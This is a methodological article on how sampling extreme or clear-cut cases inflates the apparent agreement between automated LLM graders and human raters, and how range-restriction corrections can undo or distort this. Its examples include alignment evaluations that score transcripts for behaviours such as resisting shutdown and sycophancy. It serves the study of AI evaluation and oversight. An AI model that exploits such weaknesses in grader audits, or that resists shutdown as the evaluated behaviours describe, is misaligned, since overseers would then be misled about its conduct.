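# How Extreme-Case Sampling Inflates the Apparent Reliability of Automated AI Graders

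## How automated graders are checked against people

An automated grader, also called a judge or an autograder, is a language model or classifier that scores or labels another model's output. One test of an AI model can produce thousands of answers or conversations, more than a small team could read carefully, and much of this output is now graded automatically. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluation bodies, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI systems. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found language-model graders in 46% of language-generation papers from 2025, up from less than 1% before 2023.

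Researchers check whether a grader is reliable by having people label some of the same items and comparing the two sets of labels. The items people label are the audit sample, and the target population is all the items for which the grader's scores will be used. The result depends on the grader, the people, and which items are in the sample. If most of the sampled items are clear-cut, a grader can look much more reliable than it is.

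### From transcript to headline number

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool released through Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, has a typical design. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging a user's delusions. A language model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, and a model then plays out each scenario with the model under test to produce a transcript. The grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The decision threshold, the score at or above which an item counts as showing the behaviour, is 7. The main result is the share of transcripts that reach this threshold. A later version of the tool, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, also has a judge that scores transcripts from 1 to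 10.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 transcripts in all. Their only direct comparison of the grader with human judgment used 40 hand-labelled transcripts, three or four for each of 12 behaviours. On these, the scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the model that graded the benchmark, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The team also instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, and for nine of them the evaluation distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one.

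According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), researchers usually check an automated grader by collecting expert ratings on a convenience sample, meaning whatever items are easy to get, and computing how well the grader agrees with the experts. If agreement passes some chosen level, they replace the human raters with the grader and drop the human ratings from the analysis. Kim objects that researchers seldom justify the size of the sample, and that agreement varies with the kind of item. In one study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and the grader ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same task.

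Many studies don't check their automated graders against people. Yang and colleagues found that 254 of 679 language-generation papers that used a grader between 2020 and 2025 compared it with human judgments. Among 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts in the check and 21 used one to four. In one of the more extensive checks, *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research-integrity norms, had three people label 1,000 of its 21,600 responses.

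The number of human labels needed depends on how error-prone the grader is. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a fairly error-prone grader needs about 200 human labels before the corrected score has a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. The choice of items also matters, because even a thousand labels on easy items don't show how well the grader does on harder ones.

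### What the measures mean

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, compared its automated grader with human raters on 73 responses. The raters judged 9 of the responses sycophantic. The grader flagged 6 of those 9 and none of the other 64.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which grader and human give the same label. Here it is 70 of 73, or 96%. Prevalence is the share of items that truly show the behaviour: 9 of 73, or 12%. Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the grader labels correctly, 6 of 9, or 67%. Specificity is the same share for true negatives, 64 of 64, or 100%. These last three fix what an evaluation will report:

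reported share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

With the figures above, the reported share is 8%, compared with a human figure of 12%. Lee and colleagues use this relation to show that an imperfect grader usually biases the reported share, making it too high when the behaviour is rare enough and too low when it is common enough.

Raw agreement has an obvious weakness. When nearly every item is negative, a grader that always answers "no" will agree with people nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, usually just kappa, tries to allow for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each handed out labels at random, at their own usual frequencies:

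kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the sycophancy audit, chance agreement is 0.81 because the grader and the humans both answer "no" so often. The observed agreement of 0.96 therefore gives a kappa of 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This estimate is imprecise because there are only nine positives, and the paper gives an interval from 0.42 to 1.00. The paper also reports that its raters were not independent of its author.

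The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much wider. In one check from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models set up risk predictions, the grader agreed with the authors on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. The grader called every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. Raw agreement is 97%, but the formula for kappa gives exactly zero. If the grader and the human both give every response the same single label, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports as 0 by convention. For ordered scales, weighted versions of kappa penalize small disagreements less than large ones.

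Correlation suits scores better than labels. It measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation is calculated from the scores themselves, and Spearman's, which Gupta and colleagues used, from their rank order. Correlation ignores a constant shift, so a grader that always scores two points below a human has a correlation of 1 even though it never gives the same score. If the threshold for flagging a transcript is fixed at 7, that grader would also miss every transcript the human scored 7 or 8.

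### Agreement, reliability and validity

"Reliable" has a narrower meaning in measurement theory than in common usage, where it often means that a grader agrees with humans. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects reliability with random error, which concerns whether the same procedure would give the same score if applied again. Validity concerns systematic error, or whether the score reflects what it is meant to measure.

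A grader can score consistently without agreeing with people. Gupta and colleagues had several models score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. Claude Sonnet 4 was therefore the more consistent grader, but it could have been repeating wrong scores.

Agreement with people is evidence of only one kind of validity. Chehbouni and colleagues class it as convergent validity, meaning that a new measure agrees with an accepted measure of the same thing. This helps only if the accepted measure is sound, and human labels are often unreliable. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators rated 168 images, and pairs of annotators gave the same rating only 58% of the time on average. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a sensitivity computed from human labels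 measures agreement with the annotator, and must be corrected for the annotator's own mistakes before it measures agreement with the truth.

Readers also cannot tell from an agreement figure why two raters differ. In *Skewed Score* (2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues simulated graders who disagreed so much that a standard agreement statistic fell below zero. Most of the disagreement came from a consistent difference in strictness, and agreement rose substantially when the researchers removed that difference.

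Which label people check also matters. A grading system may combine several small decisions into one verdict, which can be wrong even when each decision looks good. For this reason, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a study of methods for uncovering hidden behaviour in models, had raters check the final labels used to compute its headline figures.

Sampling is a separate problem from all of these. Even if the human labels were perfect and the grader always gave the same item the same grade, their agreement on one set of items could be a poor guide to their agreement on another.

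### How an audit sample becomes extreme

A sample is extreme when most of its items come from the ends of the scale, or when someone has removed the items in between. There are four common ways to end up with such a sample, and people usually have sensible reasons for most of them.

Auditors may choose items by the grader's own score. If the grader flags only a few percent of transcripts, a random sample of a hundred will contain very few positives, so auditors may instead take equal numbers from each end of the scale. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer software, sampled 30 runs that the grader had accepted and 30 that it had rejected for each of 16 applications, then weighted the results to match the true acceptance rates. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which studies how models invent facts about their users, sampled 100 items from each of four categories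 that the grader had assigned, and reported kappas of 0.863 and 0.900 for that balanced sample. Auditors can also choose by score and still include the middle of the scale. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* drew equal numbers at every score so that its sample would cover the whole scale and not just "its easy end", though it still had to reweight before comparing average ratings.

Some audits use items with obvious answers, because the auditor wrote them that way or picked ones that were quick to judge. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) shows how such a selection can hide disagreement, because its own check included harder categories. One person labelled 105 responses, and the grader matched 69% of the labels. It matched 35 of 38 labels for plain compliance and 18 of 21 for refusal, or 90% of the two combined, but only 5 of 27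 in a category called "safe help". An audit restricted to compliance and refusal would have overstated agreement by about twenty points.

Researchers may drop ties and disputed items after people have labelled them. *CompOrca* (2026), which labels whether responses in a training dataset comply with the request, ran its grader five times over 450 human-labelled rows. Agreement with the humans was 83.3% after one pass. When the researchers discarded every row on which the five passes did not all agree, agreement on the remaining 300 rows was 92.0%, although the grader itself had not improved. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act under risk, found a similar difference with a panel of five graders. The panel's verdict matched the human label on 37 of the 38 items where all five agreed, and on 29 of the 46 where only a majority did.

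Some graders compare two answers and pick the better one. The choice is easy when the answers come from systems of very different quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched systems to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

A plain random sample avoids all four. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in everyday conversations, drew 300 at random from its main evaluation and found that the grader's safety verdict matched the human one in 89.7% of them. That figure carries over to the whole evaluation, within sampling error and as far as the human labels are good. (Reviewers went back over the disagreements, which may have brought some labels closer to the grader's.)

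In flagged-only labelling, also called partial verification, people label only the items the grader marked as positive. Like extreme-case sampling, this method draws from an end of the scale, but it leaves out the easy negatives that make up most of a typical evaluation. It can make a grader look worse than it is, and it provides no information about the positives the grader missed.

### An invented example with 10,000 transcripts

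In this invented example, an evaluation produces 10,000 transcripts, and the grader scores 8,000 of them low (1–3), 1,400 middle (4–6) and 600 high (7–10). People reading all of them would find the behaviour in 1% of the low transcripts, 30% of the middle ones and 80% of the high ones. The decision threshold is 7, so the grader counts the 600 high transcripts as positive and the rest as negative.

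An auditor who can get human labels for 100 transcripts picks 50 at random from the low band and 50 at random from the high band. The counts below are averages over many such audits, which is why one of them is 0.5.

**Audit sample: 50 low and 50 high transcripts**

| | Human: positive | Human: negative | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader: positive (7–10) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Grader: negative (1–6) | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
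| Total | 40.5 | 59.5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.895, kappa is 0.79 and sensitivity is 0.99. On these figures the grader misses almost nothing. If people labelled every transcript, the table would be this one:

**Target population: all 10,000 transcripts**

| | Human: positive | Human: negative | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader: positive (7–10) | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Grader: negative (1–6) | 500 | 8,900 | 9,400 |
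| Total | 980 | 9,020 | 10,000 |

Now raw agreement is 0.938, kappa is 0.58 and sensitivity is 0.49, which means the grader misses more than half of the positive transcripts. The evaluation gives a rate of 6%, while people would find 9.8%. Of the 500 missed positives, 420 are in the middle band, which the auditor didn't sample. The other 80 are so rare in the low band that a sample of 50 from it will usually contain none.

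Sampling only the extremes lowers raw agreement but raises kappa. The grader is right about 99% of the low transcripts, 70% of the middle ones and 80% of the high ones. Low transcripts make up four-fifths of the population, which raises average agreement there, but only half of the audit, where the rest are high transcripts. Kappa is higher in the audit mainly because the even split between low and high transcripts cuts chance agreement from 0.85 to 0.50. An auditor who looked only at raw agreement might conclude that the sample had been a harsh test of the grader.

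If the auditor labelled only flagged transcripts, taking all 100 from the high band, raw agreement would average 0.80, compared with 0.938 in the population. Kappa would be zero because the grader would have given all of them the same label.

Like kappa, the correlation between the grader's yes-or-no labels and the human labels is higher in the audit (0.80) than in the population (0.60). The audit includes only low and high transcripts, two groups that are far apart with none in between.

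## Why correlation rises when the sample is spread out

In the invented example, the audit gave a correlation of 0.80, while the full set of transcripts would have given 0.60. Neither the grader nor the people changed how they labelled any transcript, so the whole difference came from which transcripts the auditor picked. Correlations between scores also depend on which transcripts are picked, and a simple model predicts how much they change.

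### A straight line with scatter

Suppose human scores follow the grader's scores along a straight line, with some scatter around it:

human score = intercept + slope × grader score + error

The error is the part of the human score that the grader's score doesn't predict. We assume for now that its variance is the same at every grader score. If an auditor picks transcripts by grader score, with many from the ends and few from the middle, the line relating human scores to grader scores doesn't change. People will give transcripts that the grader scored 9 the same mix of scores whether the audit includes five of them or fifty. The audit therefore has the same slope and error variance as the population, but its grader scores are more spread out.

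Correlation depends on how spread out the grader's scores are. The variance of the human scores has two parts, one from the regression line and one from the error, and the squared correlation is the line's share of the total. Spreading out the grader's scores increases the line's part without changing the error's part, so the correlation rises.

To get a formula, choose units in which both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 in the population. If the population correlation is r, the slope is also r and the error variance is 1 − r². Let U be the standard deviation of the grader's scores in the sample, divided by their standard deviation in the population. In the sample, the line contributes a variance of r²U², so the correlation is

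r_s = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

A sample has range restriction when U is below 1 and range enhancement when U is above 1. The table shows the formula's results for normally distributed grader scores.

| Items in the audit, chosen by grader score | U | r = 0.30 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle half | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Random sample | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Two outer thirds | 1.21 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
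| Two outer quarters | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Two outer tenths | 1.80 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

A grader with a population correlation of 0.50 can therefore show a sample correlation anywhere from 0.21 to 0.72, depending on which items the auditor sends for labelling. Its scores account for 25% of the variance in human scores across the population, but 52% when the sample contains only the top and bottom tenths.

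The formula also does well on real scores. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter on correcting correlations, uses the scores of several hundred people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The correlation between the tests is 0.66 for everyone and 0.43 for those who scored above 1200 on the SAT. That group's SAT scores have about half the spread of the full set (U = 0.51), so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41.

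Grader studies show both effects. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which tests models on Japanese school examinations, GPT-4o graded open-ended answers that people had also graded. Across the tested models, the correlation between accuracy as graded by GPT-4o and accuracy as graded by people was 0.90 for science and close to zero for Japanese. The paper attributes the low correlation partly to restricted range, since people had marked the models at around 25% in Japanese. There were also only four questions, so restricted range is just one possible explanation.

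*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is an example of enhancement. Its researchers divided the graders' scores into thirds and sampled from each to choose 300 responses for human rating. They warn that this deliberately widened range of scores raises the agreement figures, which apply only to that subset. Even so, the correlations for single responses reached only 0.60, for guardedness, and were as low as 0.14, for deference.

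### What extreme groups are good for

Psychologists have sampled from the extremes for more than a century. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) traces the practice to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. The method saves money when one measurement is cheap and the other expensive, as when someone has 10,000 grader scores and a budget for 100 human labels.

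Extreme-case sampling gives more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a relation that exists. Suppose the population correlation is 0.20, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of telling it apart from zero at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor needs about 190 transcripts drawn at random, or about 65 drawn from the top and bottom tenths.

Preacher and colleagues summarise the two papers that worked out most of the theory. In 1961 Feldt showed that, when scores are normally distributed, the best way to compare the average outcomes of a high group and a low group is to keep 25% to 27% of the sample at each end, almost regardless of the strength of the relation. In 1975 Alf and Abrahams compared designs with equal numbers of people and found that researchers did better by calculating a correlation from the actual scores of the extreme groups instead of reducing them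 to "high" and "low".

Feldt advised researchers to use extreme groups only to decide whether a linear relation exists, not to estimate its strength. Preacher and colleagues repeat the warning and add that nobody should include such correlations in a meta-analysis. Preacher (2015) notes that the inflation is greatest for correlations near 0.5 and fades towards 0 and 1. Many audits of graders on subjective tasks produce correlations near 0.5.

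An extreme sample is therefore a good, low-effort way to test whether a grader detects the behaviour at all. A correlation of 0.72 from the outer tenths is good evidence that it does, but poor evidence that the grader can replace a human rater on the whole set, which is usually what the audit was meant to establish.

The gain in power also depends on selecting cases before labeling them, because it comes from using a fixed number of labels at the ends of the scale. An auditor who labels a full random sample and then discards the middle gets a higher correlation but no extra power.

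Combining two distant groups raises reliability because it adds real variance between them, even if the measure is no more precise for the people in either group. Preacher and colleagues found this in a model of a 15-item questionnaire, which they used to test some researchers' argument that the middle can be dropped because middling scores are the unreliable ones. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people, was 0.81 for everyone, 0.42 in the middle half, and 0.35 in each outer quarter alone. For the two outer quarters combined, it was 0.88. An audit made up of very low and very high scores adds variance in the same way.

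### Undoing the effect of spread

The formula also runs backwards. An auditor who knows the sample correlation and U can recover the population correlation:

r = (r_s / U) / √(1 − r_s² + r_s² / U²)

This equation is Thorndike's Case 2. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives it with the two standard deviations written separately. Karl Pearson published the original version in 1903. With r_s = 0.72 and U = 1.80, this equation gives 0.50.

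Nearly everyone who uses the correction does so to raise a correlation. An army, for example, has job-performance records only for the recruits it accepted, so the correlation between its entrance test and later performance looks too low. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) illustrates this with 5,000 simulated people and a true correlation of 0.60. Among those in the top half on the test, the correlation was 0.398, and the correction raised it to 0.577. Preacher and colleagues point out that the same equation lowers a correlation calculated from extreme groups, but they had not seen any recent study use it that way.

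To apply the correction, researchers need the standard deviation of the selection scores in the whole population. *Direct Selection* notes that they often have to borrow this figure from another reference sample. An auditor of an automated grader can compute it with one line of code, because the grader has scored every transcript. A paper that reports a correlation from a selected sample could therefore easily report U beside it.

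Correcting a correlation upwards from a narrow sample makes the estimate less precise. Dunbar and Linn tabulate a case very close to the "middle half" row above, in which the population's spread is 2.6 times the sample's and the corrected correlation is 0.50. With 100 items, the standard error is 0.095 before correction and 0.173 after it. The auditor would need about 232 more items to regain the original precision. An audit of only borderline transcripts is therefore a bad basis for estimating the overall correlation, even with a perfect correction.

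Selecting items on purpose can be useful. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, proposes seven ways of choosing which items people should label, and reports up to 41% better precision than random choice in estimating one measure of agreement. The result is misleading when someone reads it as if the items had been chosen at random.

### When the correction goes wrong

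The correction depends on assumptions that a grader may not meet. Some of them are hard to check by auditing only the extremes, because the evidence lies in the middle of the score range.

**Linearity.** Human scores may level off at high and low grader scores. Suppose the population correlation is 0.50 and they level off exactly where the top and bottom tenths of grader scores begin. An audit of those tenths then gives a correlation of 0.66, less than the 0.72 in the table, and the correction lowers it to 0.44, below the population value of 0.50.

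The opposite shape is more worrying. Suppose the grader can tell the top quarter, the middle half and the bottom quarter apart, but its scores within the middle half are unrelated to the human scores. If the population correlation is again 0.50, an audit of the outer quarters gives 0.64, which the correction reduces to 0.52. That is nearly right, but the auditor couldn't know that half of the grader's scores were worthless for ranking. Preacher and colleagues point out more generally that leaving out part of the range can hide a curve and make the relation look straight. They advise against using extreme groups whenever a researcher can't rule out a curve.

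The correction also assumes that human scores scatter equally around all parts of the regression line. Graders and people probably agree more closely on blatant cases than on doubtful ones. Suppose the population correlation is again 0.50, but the error variance in the two outer quarters is half that in the middle half. An audit of the outer quarters then gives a correlation of 0.69, where the formula predicts 0.62. The correction reduces this to 0.58, which removes only some of the inflation.

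Le and Schmidt (2006) call Case 2 by far the most widely used correction, and say that it fits selection based solely on the independent variable, which in an audit is the grader's score. But auditors often select on something else. If they write obviously good and obviously bad responses, or keep only responses that people scored very high or very low, they are selecting on the human score or something close to it.

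Selecting the sample by human score inflates the correlation just as much as selecting it by grader score, because correlation treats the two variables alike. But to correct the inflation, the auditor now needs U, the ratio of sample to population standard deviation, for the human scores, and nobody knows how those vary over the whole population. The grader's U is a poor substitute, because selecting on human scores widens the spread of the grader's scores only indirectly. For example, if the population correlation is 0.50 and the audit takes the top and bottom tenths by human score, the sample correlation is 0.72. The grader's scores have a U of only 1.25, and using it in the correction gives 0.64 instead of 0.50.

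Selecting items by a third variable, such as another model's score, causes a milder version of the same problem. Dunbar and Linn simulated selection on a variable that had a correlation of 0.90 with the test, keeping the top half. The two-variable correction gave 0.54 when the true correlation was 0.60, while a three-variable correction, which also uses the selection variable, gave 0.59. In an audit that over-samples the ends, the two-variable correction overestimates instead, giving 0.63 with the same correlations when only the top and bottom tenths on the third variable are kept. An auditor who selects by a second model's score should therefore save that score for every item.

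A 10-point scale breaks several of these assumptions. A human rater can't give a score above 10 or below 1, so near the ends the line has to flatten and the scatter has to shrink. In an audit of the extremes, the flattening makes the corrected correlation too low and the shrinking scatter makes it too high. The flattening usually mattered more in the simulations of narrow samples that Dunbar and Linn review, but graders may not behave like those simulations.

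Yes-or-no labels are the extreme case of a bounded scale. In the invented example, the grader marks 6% of the population positive and 50% of the audit, so U is 2.1. Correcting the audit's correlation of 0.80 gives 0.54, but the true correlation is 0.60. The correction lowers the correlation too far this time, mainly because flagged transcripts, which have the most mixed human labels, make up a much larger share of the audit than of the population.

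Spearman's correlation rises in an extreme sample much as Pearson's does. If scores are normal and the Pearson correlation in the population is 0.50, Spearman's is 0.48 in the population and about 0.70 in the two outer tenths. The Case 2 correction doesn't work on ranks, however, because the ranks in a sample of 100 always run from 1 to 100, so their standard deviation is the same however far apart the scores are.

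A corrected correlation is therefore best treated as a rough indication of how much the sampling design inflated the raw correlation. An auditor who labels some items from every part of the scale can avoid the straight-line assumption by weighting those items, as a later section explains.

### Correlation and the size of the errors

Correlation depends on the spread of the sample because it doesn't measure agreement. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) makes this argument for doctors who want to know whether a new instrument can replace an old one. Bland and Altman used a large meter and a small one to measure how fast 17 people could breathe out, choosing people who would give a wide range of values. The correlation between the two meters was 0.94 overall, but 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and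 0.90 among those above. As they say, it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree worse within each group than they do overall.

Bland and Altman proposed looking at the differences between the two readings. The limits of agreement are the average difference plus or minus about two standard deviations of the differences, and they should contain roughly 95% of cases. The two meters' readings had a correlation of 0.94, but by these limits the small meter could read anywhere from 80 litres per minute below the large one to 76 above, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use.

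Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, returned to the subject with simulated data. Two equally good measurements of the same 100 values had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation fell to 0.60 in the lower part of the range and 0.62 in the upper part, even though the simulated errors didn't depend on the true value. They accept that measurement studies often contain far more extreme cases than a representative sample would, and think this is often desirable because it lets researchers see how the methods differ over the whole range. They object to reporting a correlation from such a sample. The birthweights in one ultrasound study they discuss had a standard deviation of 1,050 grams, against 560 grams in an unselected British sample. By the formula above, that difference in spread is enough to raise a correlation from 0.80 to 0.93.

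The usual measure of a grader's error is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's score and the human score. If the line has a slope of 1 and the scatter is constant, this average is the same however spread out the sample is.

For a noisy grader, the slope of human scores on grader scores is usually below 1, and an extreme sample then increases the mean absolute error. The grader's highest scores are partly the result of upward errors, so the human scores for those items tend to be closer to the average. Suppose grader and human scores have the same average and standard deviation, with a correlation of 0.50. The mean absolute error is 0.8 standard deviations in the population, about 1.0 in the top and bottom tenths by grader score, and 0.7 in the middle half. Across these three groups, the error rises with the correlation. An auditor who reports both numbers has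 a good chance of noticing that the sample is unusual.

The mean absolute error has the opposite weakness, because it can look good when the items' scores vary little. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The paper reported the mean absolute error as a fraction of the scale, and an intraclass correlation, which penalises constant differences between raters but still compares the disagreement with the spread of the items. On a scale of 0 to 5, MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, had the smallest error of the six benchmarks, at 0.085, but also the lowest intraclass correlation, at 0.52. ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, had a larger error, 0.130, and an intraclass correlation of 0.86.

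An error of 0.085 on that scale is a little over 0.4 points. If the human scores for a benchmark had a standard deviation of about half a point, a grader that gave every answer the average human score would do equally well. Judging a grader therefore requires both the correlation and the error, along with the spread of the human scores.

Correlation ignores differences in strictness, which can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with human markers on student essays. On one Brazilian exam with a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human markers on average and the strictest 189 points below. The models also averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Sorting essays by the human score will produce some of this pattern by itself, for the reason given above about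 lucky errors. In an audit with equal numbers from those two fifths, the models would appear 77 points too strict on average, which is wrong for both groups.

### When the spread comes from mixing unlike items

Pooling items from very different groups, such as easy and hard tasks or good and bad systems, also spreads out a sample, even if no one chooses items by score. The grader then gets credit for telling the groups apart, which may be much easier than ranking the items within each group.

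Li and colleagues' data show how large this credit can be. When they pooled all 150 items on the 0-to-5 scale, the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.85. When each benchmark was analyzed separately, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 for three of them and between 0.52 and 0.58 for the other three. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would wrongly expect good agreement on open-ended answers and summaries. The separate figures are imprecise because each benchmark has only 25 items, but the gap between the two groups is large.

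A smaller study has a similar pattern. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) examines models that tidy up decompiled code, meaning source code that a program has reconstructed from machine code. A person and a language model each scored 20 raw outputs and the 20 refined versions on four qualities. The rank correlation between the two raters was higher for the qualities on which the person saw a bigger difference between raw and refined code:

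| Quality | Human's average gap, refined minus raw | Rank correlation, human and grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usefulness of comments | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| Clarity of names | 2.55 | 0.84 |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 0.77 |
| Clarity of structure | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Four rows are too few to establish the cause, and comments may be easier to judge than structure. But a wider gap between the two groups would produce this ordering even if the grader were equally good at all four. The study also found that the grader's gap for overall usefulness was 2.8 times the human's. The paper concludes that researchers should check graders on the size of effects as well as on ranking.

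*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) is the most detailed study of pooling. It examines best-of-n selection, where a model writes several answers to one prompt and a grader picks the one to use. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each, and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. The study measures agreement with reference scores that came with the dataset, and Landesberg collected no new human ratings.

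Over all 20,000 answers, the correlation between grader and reference was 0.47, which many teams would accept. But when the grader had to choose the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have brought. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The correlation of 0.47 partly reflects differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones, which raises or lowers both the grader's scores and the reference scores. These differences made up 74% of the variance in the grader's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help to choose between four answers to the same prompt. Landesberg removed them by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, then correlated what was left. This within-prompt correlation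 was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.30).

The overall correlation is the sum of the between-prompt and within-prompt correlations, each weighted according to how much of the variance it covers. With Landesberg's figures, the within-prompt part accounts for about 0.06 of the overall 0.47, and differences between prompts account for the other 0.41.

Then comes the closest thing in the study to an extreme-case sample. The dataset had a fifth answer for each prompt, which a model had written to be deliberately unhelpful. When Landesberg added these answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. The grader ordered 98% of the pairs with one normal and one unhelpful answer correctly, leaving out ties, and it was no better than before at ordering the normal ones, where the figure stayed at 68%. (A few very bad systems do the same to comparisons of machine-translation metrics.)

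Weak within-prompt judgment explains only part of the poor selection results. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and the choice between tied answers was random. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties nearly disappeared, and it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21% on the same pairs. In a stricter test with all six pairings of four answers, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. The scoring format matters, but no format matched perfect selection.

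Overall correlation was higher than within-prompt correlation for every grader in the study. On a shared set of 500 prompts, the best of five graders had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and the weakest had 0.31 and 0.23. On a set of mathematics problems with right and wrong answers, differences between prompts made up only 30% of the variance in the reference labels. If pooling causes the gap between the two correlations, the gap should be smaller there, and it was, with correlations of 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts.

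An auditor should choose which of the two correlations to report based on what the scores are for. Landesberg accepts that an overall figure can be right for comparing whole models across many prompts. In an alignment evaluation, someone searching thousands of mixed transcripts for the worst ones benefits from a grader that can tell a dangerous scenario from a harmless one. Someone comparing two models on the same scenarios needs the within-scenario figure, which a correlation pooled over many behaviours, like Gupta and colleagues' 0.86, doesn't provide.

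Pooling can also lower a correlation. If a grader scores coding answers generously and essays strictly, while people do the reverse, it may rank answers well within each group and still have a correlation near zero, or negative, when the groups are combined. Readers can't tell such a grader from one that ranks badly within both groups if they see only the pooled correlation.

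## Kappa, base rates and balanced samples

Yes-or-no labels have a spread too, and prevalence determines it. If 5% of transcripts show a behaviour, nearly all the human labels are "no", which leaves little variation for a grader to match. Variation is greatest when half the sample is positive and half is negative. Auditors often aim for that split, which has a large effect on kappa.

### Two paradoxes

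Kappa is the gain over chance agreement divided by the largest possible gain. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described two ways it produces surprising values. Each row below shows how two raters, A and B, might label the same 100 items.

| Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
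| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The top two rows have the same raw agreement but very different kappas. In the first row, both raters say "yes" about half the time, so chance agreement is about 0.50. In the second, A says "yes" to 90 items and B to 85, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most 0.22, and here it exceeds chance by 0.07.

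The bottom two rows show the other paradox. In the third row, one rater says "yes" to 60 items and the other to 70. In the fourth, the counts are 60 and 30. The raters in the fourth row disagree much more about how common the behaviour is, yet their kappa is twice as high, because raters who say "yes" at such different rates agree less often by chance.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe two indices that Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993 for reporting alongside kappa. The prevalence index is the "both yes" count minus the "both no" count, divided by the total. The bias index is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, also divided by the total. With a little algebra, they give the chance agreement:

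chance agreement = (1 + prevalence index² − bias index²) / 2

For a given raw agreement, then, a lopsided prevalence lowers kappa and a difference in strictness raises it.

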